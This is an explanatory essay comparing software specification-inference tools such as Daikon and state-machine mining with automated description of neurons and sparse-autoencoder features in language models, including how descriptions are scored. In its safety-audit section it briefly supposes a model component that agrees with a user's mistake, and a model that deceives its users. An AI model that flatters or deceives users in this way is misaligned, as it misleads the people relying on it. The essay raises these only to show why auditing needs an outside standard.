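# Auditing AI Model Components with Methods from Program Specification Inference

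## What an inferred specification is and what corresponds to it in a neural network

Specification inference is a branch of software engineering whose tools analyse a program's code, or record the program as it runs, and produce statements about what it does. Interpretability is a branch of AI research with a similar aim for the inside of a neural network. Its tools record the activity of one part of a model and produce a short text about that part. Engineers have inferred specifications since the late 1990s, while researchers began using one language model to describe the parts of another around 2023. Both fields try to infer from behaviour what the parts of a working system do when nobody has written it down.

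Programmers rarely write formal specifications because the work is tedious and difficult (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*). This matters most for verification tools, which check a property against every possible run of a program and are of little use until somebody supplies the property. The project page *Specification Mining* describes the source of those properties as an open question. The problem is worse for neural networks. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) points out that they learn from examples, often without any high-level statement of requirements.

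### A stack and its specification

A specification is a precise description of a program's behaviour, in the definition that Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, adopt. Their simplest worked example is a stack, a pile from which a program can remove only the item it added last. The code keeps the items in an array, a row of slots numbered from zero, and stores the position of the top item in a variable, `topOfStack`. When the stack is empty, `topOfStack` is -1. Daikon, a tool from MIT that infers properties from a program's runs, printed these two lines among others:

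- `topOfStack >= -1`
- `topOfStack <= theArray.length - 1`

If the array has ten slots, the index lies between -1 and 9. This is an invariant, a property that holds every time execution reaches a given point. Here the points are the start and end of every public operation on the stack. A precondition holds when a procedure starts, and a postcondition holds when it finishes. For the procedure that creates a new stack, Daikon printed the precondition that the requested capacity is at least zero, and the postconditions that the array has exactly that capacity and that `topOfStack` is -1. For `isFull`, which tests whether the stack is full, it printed a more logically complex postcondition, that the procedure returns "true" exactly when `topOfStack` equals the array length minus one.

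These lines form a partial specification, which constrains behaviour without fixing an output for every input. For example, none of them specifies what happens when a program adds an item. Nimmer and Ernst hold that no single specification is the best or correct one for a program, because proving that the code never crashes requires different statements from proving that it returns the right answer.

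### The parts of a network and their descriptions

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Its smallest unit of interest is the neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward part, which activates on an input when its value for that input is positive. Neurons are hard to describe because a single one often activates on several unrelated kinds of text. Attention heads are larger units that carry information from one position in the text to another.

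For that reason many researchers describe features instead. They train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If h is the list of numbers at some point in the model, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

h ≈ b + Dz

where b is a constant, each column of D is a direction, and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Each column is a feature, and its coefficient is how strongly the feature activates on that input. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective, which penalises the error of the approximation and adds a penalty that keeps z sparse. Human concepts appear nowhere in that objective, so the claim that a feature stands for one needs evidence of its own.

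A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name.

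A description is what a tool or a person writes about a component. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The labels averaged about three words, and the most common, "plural nouns", was attached to 101 features. Language models now write most descriptions, in much the same style. Some of the experts' side notes include details that the label "plural nouns" omits: one feature activated in algebra, another in scientific text, and beside a third the annotator wrote "not sure if spurious". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, which seems appropriate for such a short phrase.

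### Soundness, completeness, precision and recall

An inferred specification is sound if every statement in it is true of every possible run, and complete if it lacks nothing that its user needs. Few are perfect on either count, so researchers measure degrees. Precision is the share of reported statements that are correct, and recall is the share of needed statements that the tool reported. Nimmer and Ernst, who call precision "a measure of soundness" and recall "a measure of completeness", computed both with a static checker, a tool that reasons about all possible runs of a program from its code. With V for the reported statements that the checker could prove, U for those it could not, and M for the statements it needed but did not get,

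precision = V / (V + U), and recall = V / (V + M).

Suppose Daikon prints six invariants. The checker proves four, and an engineer has to add one by hand before the whole program passes. Precision is then 4/6, or 0.67, and recall is 4/5, or 0.80. Both figures depend on how invariants are judged: a true invariant that the checker can't prove lowers precision, and recall here is the share of invariants needed to prove that the program never hits a run-time error.

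Interpretability researchers use the same two ratios but count activations instead of statements. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the description predicts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but for which the explanation "stop" had received a high score. If a corpus contains a hundred uses of "stop", ten of them in those phrases, the description "stop" predicts all ten activations, so its recall is 1.0. Its precision is 0.1, because only ten of the hundred activations it predicts occur. A score that depends mainly on recall therefore favors descriptions that are too broad, such as this one.

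The word "sound" can mislead readers because it has different meanings in logic and in bug detection. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace it to logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. Builders of bug detectors call a tool sound if it can find every error of a certain class. The two meanings are consistent if the detector's output is treated as the verdict "no errors of that class", because a detector that finds every such error never gives that verdict falsely. It may still raise any number of false alarms, so its list of warnings can have low precision.

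"Complete" has even more senses. A static checker is usually called complete if it raises no false alarms. A specification can be called complete if it fully maps inputs to outputs, or if it contains enough statements for a given proof. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the task. They separate this from faithfulness, which requires only that the circuit perform the task as well as the whole model. They distinguish the two because GPT-2 has backup heads, which take over the copying of names when a researcher disables the regular ones, so a circuit without the backups can be faithful but incomplete. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, add what they call "a second sense of completeness", which is whether components chosen on one batch of prompts also work on a fresh batch. A software engineer would call that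 a test for overfitting, which means reporting a pattern as general when it holds only on the inputs examined.

### Where the two fields correspond

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, and its neurons or feature directions to the program's variables. The table below extends this analogy from the objects under study to the tools and the evidence.

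| Program | Neural network | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite: the inputs on which the program runs while a tool watches | Text corpus: the passages on which the model runs while a tool records its activity | Close; each limits what the tool can find |
| Trace: the recorded values of variables | Recorded activations of a component | Close |
| Invariant | Description | Loose; a formula against a phrase |
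| Precondition and postcondition | What activates a component, and what its activity does to the output | Loose |
| Counterexample: an input on which the statement is false | Unexpected activation, or silence where the description predicts activity | Depends on a threshold |
| Mutant: a copy of the program with a small deliberate fault | Altered model, with a component disabled or changed | Same manipulation, different purpose |

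The mutants in the last row are faulty copies of a program that engineers make to test a specification. If every statement in the specification remains true of a faulty copy, the specification is too weak to exclude that fault. Wang and colleagues instead altered GPT-2 to learn whether a head mattered to the task, replacing the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. An experimenter can also use an altered model to test a description, by predicting from the description alone what the alteration will do.

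The matches are looser where programs and neural networks differ. An invariant is either true or false at each program point, whereas a feature can be active to varying degrees. A feature may respond strongly to "dogs", faintly to "scissors" and very faintly to "news", so someone has to choose the level above which a response counts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* acknowledges that its precision and recall measure only whether a feature is active, so they don't distinguish a barely active feature from a strongly active one.

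A free-text description can also be ambiguous. `topOfStack >= -1` has one meaning, and a single run with the index at -2 refutes it. "Plural nouns" could mean that the feature activates only on plural nouns, that it activates on all of them, or that both are roughly true. If the feature does not activate on "geese", that refutes the second reading but not the first. Low recall is evidence against the first reading and low precision is evidence against the second, but no single text can refute the third. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions also change with the prompt and the model used to write them.

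Some researchers use programs or logical rules instead of free text. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) objects that natural-language descriptions may be ambiguous or hard to formalise, and proposes short programs that imitate attention heads. An experimenter can replace a head with its program and check whether the model still behaves as before. Gopinath and colleagues infer rules in a form that software engineers use, a precondition that implies a postcondition. The precondition is a set of conditions on the neurons of one layer, such as "neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off", and the postcondition is a property of the output, such as "the network chooses label 1". Such rules can be proved, but they are harder to read. One of their rules for recognising a handwritten 5 consists of twelve numerical thresholds.

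Even the choice of what to describe is less settled in a network than in a program. A programmer has already divided the program's memory into named variables, and Daikon uses that division. A network's features come from a separate training process. Olah found the word "feature" itself "surprisingly hard" to define. Defining it as a meaningful property of the input excludes properties that humans do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input allows arbitrary mixtures, such as a detector of cars and cats.

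### What a system does and what it should do

An inferred specification can differ from the one an engineer would like to have in two ways. The first is that it describes what a program did on the inputs examined, which may not be what it does in general. For the stack, Daikon also reported that no stored item is ever null (the value programmers use for "nothing here"). The code does not require this. Ernst and colleagues explain that it held because the test suite never put a null on the stack. More varied tests can reduce this difference, and a static checker can sometimes eliminate it.

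The other gap is between what a program does and what its designer meant it to do. In an early version of the same stack, the operations that remove a single item also cleared its slot, but the operation that empties the whole stack did not clear the slots, so Daikon did not print the invariant that unused slots are null. This output was accurate for the faulty program, but Nimmer and Ernst knew how such a stack should behave, so they noticed that the invariant was missing and corrected the code. They write that no checker can assess how well a specification reflects the programmer's intent.

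*Automated API Property Inference Techniques*, a 2013 survey of more than 60 techniques by Robillard, Bodden and colleagues, makes the same distinction using the terms "pattern" and "rule". A pattern is a common way of using a software library, which a tool can observe, while a rule is a required way, which a developer or analyst asserts. For example, if most programs call `open` before `read`, that order is a pattern. It becomes a rule when someone who knows the library confirms that the order is required.

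The maxim of *Specification Mining* is "Common behavior is correct behavior". It assumes that people have already debugged a working program well enough for its common behaviour to hint at the correct behaviour. Even so, an expert still examines and refines the result. The maxim transfers poorly to a component of a neural network, because no designer decided what feature 4,012 should respond to and nobody debugged it against a plan. A component's regular behaviour is evidence about the training data and the training process, but very little evidence that the behaviour is acceptable.

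A safety audit therefore needs a requirement from another source, such as a law, a contract or the developer's published policy for the model. Suppose "activates when the user is mistaken and the reply agrees anyway" is an accurate description of a component. Whether the component is a defect, a harmless detector or a useful alarm depends on what the model ought to do with the information. The tool built by Gopinath and colleagues can use the network's outputs alone to find which neuron conditions lead a classifier to answer "5". To find which conditions lead it to answer "5" correctly, the tool needs labels from outside the network that give the digit each image shows. Similarly, an auditor who asks whether a language model deceives its users needs a standard for deception that does not come from the model's own behaviour.

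## How the two kinds of tool produce their statements

An auditor who has found a standard elsewhere still needs an accurate account of what the program or network does, which inference tools supply. Both kinds of tool record activity on a set of inputs, propose statements that would fit the records, and check them against recorded activity. They differ mainly in where the statements come from. The builders of an invariant detector list the possible statement forms in advance, whereas a language model writes a new phrase for each component.

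### Daikon

Daikon first instruments the program by adding instructions that write the values of variables to a trace file whenever execution reaches the start or end of a procedure. An engineer then runs the test suite, and each visit to one of these points adds a row of values to the file.

The candidate statements come from templates, which are formulas with blanks for variables and constants. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) lists the templates in an early version of Daikon. For one numeric variable, they include x = a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≠ 0, and "x leaves remainder a when divided by b". For two variables, they include y = ax + b and x < y, and for three, z = ax + by + c and functions such as z = max(x, y). Templates for sequences include "the items are in ascending order" and "a given number is among the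 items". By 2007, Daikon checked 75 kinds of invariant, according to Ernst and colleagues.

Daikon applies each template to every variable, pair or triple of variables that fits it. A procedure with ten numeric variables has 10 single variables, 45 pairs and 120 triples, so there are soon thousands of candidates. Daikon also adds derived variables, which are expressions that may interest a programmer even if the program doesn't contain them, such as an array's length, its last element or the sum of its items. When Ernst, Cockrell and their colleagues ran a textbook program that adds up an array B, Daikon was able to report that the result equals sum(B) only because sum(B) was among the derived variables.

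Daikon starts by assuming every candidate is true, then goes through the trace row by row and discards a candidate at the first row that violates it. Most candidates fail early, which reduces the computation needed. If a template has unknown constants, Daikon determines them from the first few rows. For example, it uses three independent rows to find a, b and c in z = ax + by + c, then checks the resulting equation against every later row.

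The 2001 paper illustrates this with a procedure called `inc`, which adds y to a stored number and returns the new value. These are the first four of its seven rows of trace, without the columns for memory addresses:

| Call | Number before | y | Number after | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Seven of the many possible candidates fare as follows:

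| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| after < before | Call 1 violates it |
| after = 3 | Fits call 1; call 2 violates it |
| before leaves remainder 2 when divided by 11 | Fits calls 1 and 2; call 3 violates it |
| y = 1 | Survives |
| after = before + 1 | Survives |
| after = before + y | Survives |
| returned = after | Survives |

The other three rows of the trace don't eliminate any of the four survivors.

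Daikon also removes redundant statements, which follow logically from others. For the stack, `topOfStack < theArray.length` follows from `topOfStack <= theArray.length - 1`, so Daikon outputs only the second. It avoids checking most redundant candidates at all. If two variables are always equal, it tests only one of them, and if a variable has always been 5, it does not test whether the variable is odd. Ernst and colleagues report that such rules reduce the number of checks by 99%.

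In the `inc` example, "after = before + y" follows from "y = 1" and "after = before + 1", so the tool drops it as redundant, even though it is the statement that describes the code. The other two hold only because every test passed 1 as y. If another test called `inc` with a stored value of 6 and a y of 5, the result would be 11, which would rule out both of them and leave "after = before + y" in the output.

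Finally, Daikon drops statements that could easily hold by chance and prints the rest. No recorded run violated the printed statements, but proving that they hold in every possible run requires a static checker.

### Mining the order of events

A Daikon invariant holds at a particular point in a program. Many other programming rules concern the order of operations. For example, a program must open a connection before reading from it and should close it afterwards. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that learns such rules from recorded calls.

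The main example is the socket, an object through which a program communicates over a network. A server creates a socket, binds it to an address, listens, accepts a connection, reads and writes any number of times, and closes. A trace lists these calls with the values each one received and returned. Because a real trace mixes calls about many connections, the tool cuts it into short scenarios. It starts from a kind of call the user has named, such as `accept`, and collects nearby calls that share values with it. For instance, if `socket` returned 7 and `bind` received 7, the two calls belong together. The tool then replaces 7 with a neutral name, so that scenarios that differ only in such numbers become identical. The tool needs an expert to list, for each library, which calls change an object's state and which depend on it.

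The tool learns a state machine from the scenarios. A state machine is a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow is labeled with the name of a call. The machine permits a sequence of calls if the labels along some path from the start to the end match that sequence. The tool builds the machine with a variant of k-tails, a classic algorithm that merges states if the same sequences of up to k calls can follow them.

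Suppose there are three scenarios: open, read, close; open, read, read, close; and open, read, read, read, close. The algorithm first arranges them as a tree, in which scenarios share a path until they diverge, with a separate state after each read. For each state, the algorithm lists every sequence of up to k calls that can follow. With k = 1, the states after the first and second reads both have the list {read, close}, and the state after the third has only {close}. The algorithm merges the two states with identical lists, and the read arrow between them becomes a loop. The resulting machine permits any number of reads, although no scenario contained more than three.

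With k = 2 the lists differ, because two more reads can follow the first read but not the second. The states therefore stay separate, and the machine permits only one, two or three reads. Increasing k makes the machine reproduce the recorded runs more exactly and generalise less, which reduces the risk of permitting wrong sequences.

The variant that Ammons and colleagues used also takes frequency into account. It merges states that are about equally likely to produce the same short sequences, and gives each arrow a weight. Another program, called the corer, then removes arrows that scenarios rarely cross, on the assumption that rare behaviour is irrelevant or wrong. To find these arrows, the corer computes how likely a path is to cross each one. Low counts alone don't identify them, because the only arrow out of the start may have a count of 5 while a later loop has a count of 10,000, even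 though every path has to cross the first arrow.

Relying on frequencies has a theoretical justification. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no procedure can learn every language of this kind from correct examples alone. Any finite set of examples fits both a finite set of sequences and an infinite one, and the examples alone give no reason to prefer either. Frequencies provide a reason, and they also allow for a few faulty runs among the examples. Even so, the learner that Ammons and colleagues chose is not guaranteed to come close to the true machine.

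To look for faults, they recorded traces of 16 programs for X11, a system that manages windows on a screen. The X11 manual requires a program that claims the "selection", the text a user has marked for copying, to pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. They mined a specification from the first program's trace and tested the other 15 against it in turn. Whenever a trace failed, an expert decided whether the program or the specification was at fault. If the specification was at fault, the tool learned a new one with the failed trace included.

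Four of the fifteen traces passed. Six failed because the specification was still too narrow, three broke the rule harmlessly, and two revealed bugs. The final machine had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the manual's English.

This result depended heavily on the expert. The tool did not find the rule when it learned from all the programs at once, because several traces violated it. The training set was also too small for the corer, so the expert pruned the machine by hand. Ammons and colleagues later compared the corer's results with the expert's and found that they differed on 5 of 27 states. Common behaviour was a useful guide to correct behaviour here only after a person had removed some of the incorrect behaviour.

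### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

Large-scale automatic description of language models' neurons began at OpenAI with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The pipeline first runs tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keeps those on which a given neuron activates most strongly. GPT-4 receives these excerpts as lists of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with the neuron's activation beside it, and writes a short description. A separate copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then receives the description and some text, but not the true activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. If aᵢ is the true activation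 on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both averages are 2, the top of the fraction is 60, and the bottom is √(48 × 80), or about 62. The score is therefore 0.97. The simulator missed one of the two activations completely, but that activation was weak, so the error barely lowered the score.

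OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. According to its summary, just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, most descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the number scoring at least 0.8 as about 1,700. Either count is less than 1% of the neurons.

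A wrong description can still get a high score. Huang and colleagues point out that each score is based on only ten texts, the five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what this description predicts is false, but only a text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding one among five random texts is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score. Daikon would discard an equally wrong invariant at the first counterexample, but only if the trace contains one.

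A correlation with activity also leaves open whether the description accounts for the neuron's role in the model. Bills and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in their notes on the method. An experimenter replaces the neuron's activity with the simulated values and measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. Call the average distance D(sim). The experimenter then fixes the neuron at its mean activation and measures the distance again, as D(mean). The score is

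1 − D(sim) / D(mean)

The score is 1 if the simulated neuron leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if the simulation is no better than a constant. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so the project relied mostly on the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

The same notes report that scores fell as the subject model grew. Part of the problem seemed to be that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues searched for other directions in the model's activity, adjusting each one to make it easier to describe. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the search optimised the score itself, but it suggested that neurons were the wrong unit to describe.

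### SAE features and cheaper scores

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided a different and much larger set of units to describe. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for describing SAE features. They recorded the features' activity on 10 million tokens of text, then showed the language model Llama 3.1 70B forty short excerpts for each feature, with the activating tokens marked. They estimated that describing a million features would cost $200.

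The choice of excerpts affects the description much as a test suite affects an invariant. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts with the highest activations, they often got concise descriptions that failed on weaker activations. Excerpts drawn evenly from the whole range of activations sometimes led to descriptions too broad to be useful. Some features had no excerpts because they never activated, just as a test suite may never call some procedures. In one large autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never activated on the 10 million tokens, but only 1% never activated on text closer to the model's training data.

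Simulating every token is slow and not fully suited to a feature that is nearly always inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a classifier, which should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. For their detection score, a language model is given the description and a few whole texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, describes a version of the test that uses 50 activating texts for each feature (five from each tenth of the range of activation strength) and 20 random texts that do not activate it. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%. The group therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts the judge accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects, which gives that judge 50%. A judge that accepts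 40 of the 50 and rejects 18 of the 20 gets (0.80 + 0.90) / 2, or 85%.

A second test, fuzzing, takes its name from a software-testing technique that feeds a program random or malformed inputs. The judge reads texts in which some tokens are marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. In some texts the marks are deliberately wrong. A description that names the right word but omits the context, such as "stop" for a feature that needs "don't stop", can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so a gap between the scores indicates what the description is missing. However, when EleutherAI's researchers inspected results by hand, they found that the judge failed badly on the texts with wrong marks, perhaps because the task was too hard for it.

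At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with a small commercial model cost about $125 by either detection or fuzzing, and $4,700 by simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two approaches agree only partly.

Paulo and colleagues tried two other ways of using a description to separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. The first uses the description as a search query. A small model converts the query and the texts into lists of numbers, and the texts most similar to the query should be those that activate the feature. In the second, a language model assigns a probability to each text, once given the real description and once given a fixed dummy description. A good description should raise the probability of activating texts more than that of other texts. The first was the fastest of all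 the methods, and the second agreed least with the rest.

The detection and fuzzing tests have since become common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which studied features of a small Llama model, reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. That conclusion seems generous, because at the median the judge still misclassifies about one text in four. EleutherAI's researchers also warn that random texts are a weak test of precision. A random text rarely resembles the activating ones, so the judge can reject it using even a vague description.

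### Descriptions of what a feature does to the output

All of these descriptions concern what activates a component, not what effect it has. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

Some features have a simple effect and no simple trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score was 0.6. They propose to score descriptions of such effects by intervention. The experimenter generates one text normally and another with the feature's activity changed, and a language model computes how probable the description is given each text. With z for the description, the score is the average over many prompts of

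log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | normal text)

If the changed text contains many words about reputation, the description "words associated with reputation" becomes more probable and the score is positive. The intervention must be equally strong for all features, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a single word, which is very easy to describe.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also generate the descriptions from effects. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, uses the fact that a language model's last step converts its internal activity into a number for every token in its vocabulary. They apply that step directly to the feature's direction v:

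w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling of its activity and W is the matrix that converts the activity to token scores. The largest entries of w belong to tokens that the feature promotes, and the smallest to tokens that it suppresses. The fifty tokens at each end go to a language model, which writes a description. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text corpus. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, forces the feature to a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

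One of their features activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they indicate that it brings in "war" as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each description two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, they amplify the feature while the model containing it writes text, and do the same with two random features. They then ask a judge which of the three sets of texts fits the description, where a random guess would be right a third of the time.

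Descriptions from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions from effects generally did better on the output test. The gaps varied, and the largest were 15 to 30%. Combinations of the two did best overall, and for the features of Gemma 2 2B they improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests. Both tests are fairly lenient, though. The input test counts any positive difference as a pass, and the output test requires only that a description fit its own feature better than two features chosen at random. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of how to evaluate descriptions of neurons, covers only descriptions of inputs. It leaves rigorous evaluation of descriptions of outputs to future work, because that needs a different methodology.

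### Agents that design their own experiments

In the pipelines described so far, a tool writes its description from a fixed batch of records, whereas a researcher would go on to try new inputs. OpenAI's project did this to a limited extent. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a description, the pipeline recorded the neuron's activity on them, and GPT-4 revised the description. Revising descriptions this way raised the scores.

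MAIA, a 2024 system for studying models that classify images, has a language model run the whole investigation. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the language model can retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and check the neuron's response before choosing the next experiment. For example, if a neuron activates on pictures of dogs on grass, the language model can remove the grass and check whether the neuron still activates.

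Later agents study the features of language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives an agent tools to generate, refine and rank hypotheses about features of Gemma 2 2B. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) maintains three linked hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and what function connects the two. After each round of scores, the agent decides which hypothesis to revise. It can vary the context around a word to find the exact condition for activation, or change the feature's activity at the token where it is strongest and record what the model writes next. It also saves successful revisions as "skills" to reuse on later features.

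Daikon has no equivalent of this, since it takes the test suite as given. For the `inc` procedure, an agent could have suspected that y was not always 1 and called the procedure with 5. But Daikon treats counterexamples more strictly. It discards a violated invariant, whereas an agent can repair a refuted description by adding an exception. For example, the agent can change "years" to "years, except in dates of birth", and keep adding exceptions until the description fits everything it has tried. This is also overfitting, and it can be detected only by testing the description on inputs that the agent did not use.

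An agent may also try to explain a neuron that has no well-defined function. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that MAIA and similar methods overlook this possibility and concentrate on the inputs with the highest activations. Daikon may report no invariants for a variable, but a language model asked to describe twenty excerpts will normally produce a description.

### What each kind of tool can express

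Templates limit what an invariant detector can find, however good its test suite. The 2001 version of Daikon could not report a linear relation among four variables, or the rules that keep a red-black tree (a type of search tree) in balance. Ernst, Cockrell and their colleagues left such statements out to limit computation and complexity, though users could add their own templates. In one of their examples, a programmer might prefer to read that a certain variable marks the next place to append a character to a pattern. Daikon had no template for that, so it reported related, simpler facts, such as that the variable starts at zero and regularly goes up by one, and the programmers worked out the rest.

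State machines cannot count without bound. Ammons and colleagues describe a program that reserves n blocks of memory and later releases all n. No finite state machine can express the rule that the two numbers must match for every n. Their tool avoids the problem by examining one block at a time, so the rule is only that the program must reserve the block and then release it.

The advantage of a fixed list is that a missing statement is informative. Two programmers who used Daikon to modify a text-replacement program expected the variable `lj` always to be smaller than `j`. Daikon did not print that invariant, although it had a template for it. They searched the trace and found calls in which `j` was 1 and `lj` was 100, which corrected their understanding before they changed the code. We can't draw the same kind of conclusion when a word is missing from a free-text description. If a description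 does not mention algebra, the feature may be inactive on algebra, the excerpts may not have contained any, or the language model may have described something else instead.

Earlier interpretability methods had a closer equivalent of templates. Feldhus and Kopf recount that these methods compared a component's activity with a fixed set of concepts chosen by researchers, and could miss anything outside the set. Free text removes that limit because a language model can write a description that no one foresaw, such as "war in the context of business".

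The price is uncertainty about when a description is false. Huang and colleagues take the description "years between 2000 and 2003" and ask whether it includes 2000 and 2003 themselves. English usage varies, and they remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". Their solution is to replace the description with a set of strings. If E is the set and a(q) is the neuron's activation on the string q, the description becomes the claim that

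a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in E

for every q in a test set. This claim has definite counterexamples. The neuron might be silent on "2001", or active on "pizza". But somebody has to decide what belongs in E, and the claim is only as precise as that decision. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets. This was reasonable for measuring errors, but it means that the error rates do not reflect the vagueness.

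Some proposals lie between the two. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. If the description is "3 × dog + 1 × pet", the predicted activation is 3 times the probability that the input shows a dog plus the probability that it shows a pet. A pet dog should produce an activation of 4, and a pet cat an activation of 1. The weighted sum predicts the strength of the response, which the phrase "dogs and other pets" does not. A person or a model still has to judge whether an input shows a pet, and two judges may disagree about a goldfish or a farm cat. Short programs that imitate attention heads are closer to the software engineer's kind of statement. Oca, an invariant detector, starts from software engineering and moves towards the other kind of tool by using a language model.

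## Tests on new inputs and how often inferred statements fail them

An inference tool has already discarded every candidate statement that its records contradict, so those records cannot show which of the remaining statements are false in general, but new inputs can. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Metrics.Net, an open-source C# library whose procedure `Increment` adds a number, `value`, to a stored counter. Daikon correctly reported that the counter must exist, but it also reported that the counter is always 0 when the procedure starts and always equals `value` when the procedure finishes. These last two statements overfit the project's tests, which call `Increment` many times but never twice on the same counter. If a program adds 3 to a new counter and then adds 4, the counter is at 3 when the second call starts and at 7 when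 it finishes, which refutes both statements.

One easy way to check inferred invariants is to hold back some of the tests. Hellendoorn and colleagues ran a random tenth of each project's tests, repeated this 100 times, and checked the invariants from each run against the traces from the other runs. Suppose a procedure that returns absolute values appears in 25 traces and never receives a zero in five of them. Those five traces yield the invariant that the result is at least 1. Only 5 of the 25 traces support it, so it scores 0.2 and counts as invalid. The correct invariant, that the result is at least 0, holds in all 25.

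This check would miss the error about `Increment`. No test in the suite calls the procedure twice on one counter, so every sample of tests supports the false statement. Held-out tests expose an overfitted invariant only if they differ from the other tests in the relevant way.

### Oca and Daikon

Daikon works from recorded values and ignores the source code, even though the code of `Increment` shows that the counter doesn't have to be 0. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) introduces Oca, which uses the code as well.

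Oca asks a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) for up to five invariants, written as Java expressions, for the start and end of each procedure. The prompt includes the procedure's code, the variables available at that point and a summary of the surrounding class. Oca discards any invariants that are malformed or trivially true, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs the project's existing tests. It reports an invariant if the tests reach it at least once and never make it false. Oca thus replaces Daikon's templates with a language model but still uses tests to reject false invariants.

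A procedure from the Spring framework illustrates the difference. The procedure converts a collection to a requested type, and if the collection already has a suitable type, it returns the collection unchanged. Oca reported exactly that:

`!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source`

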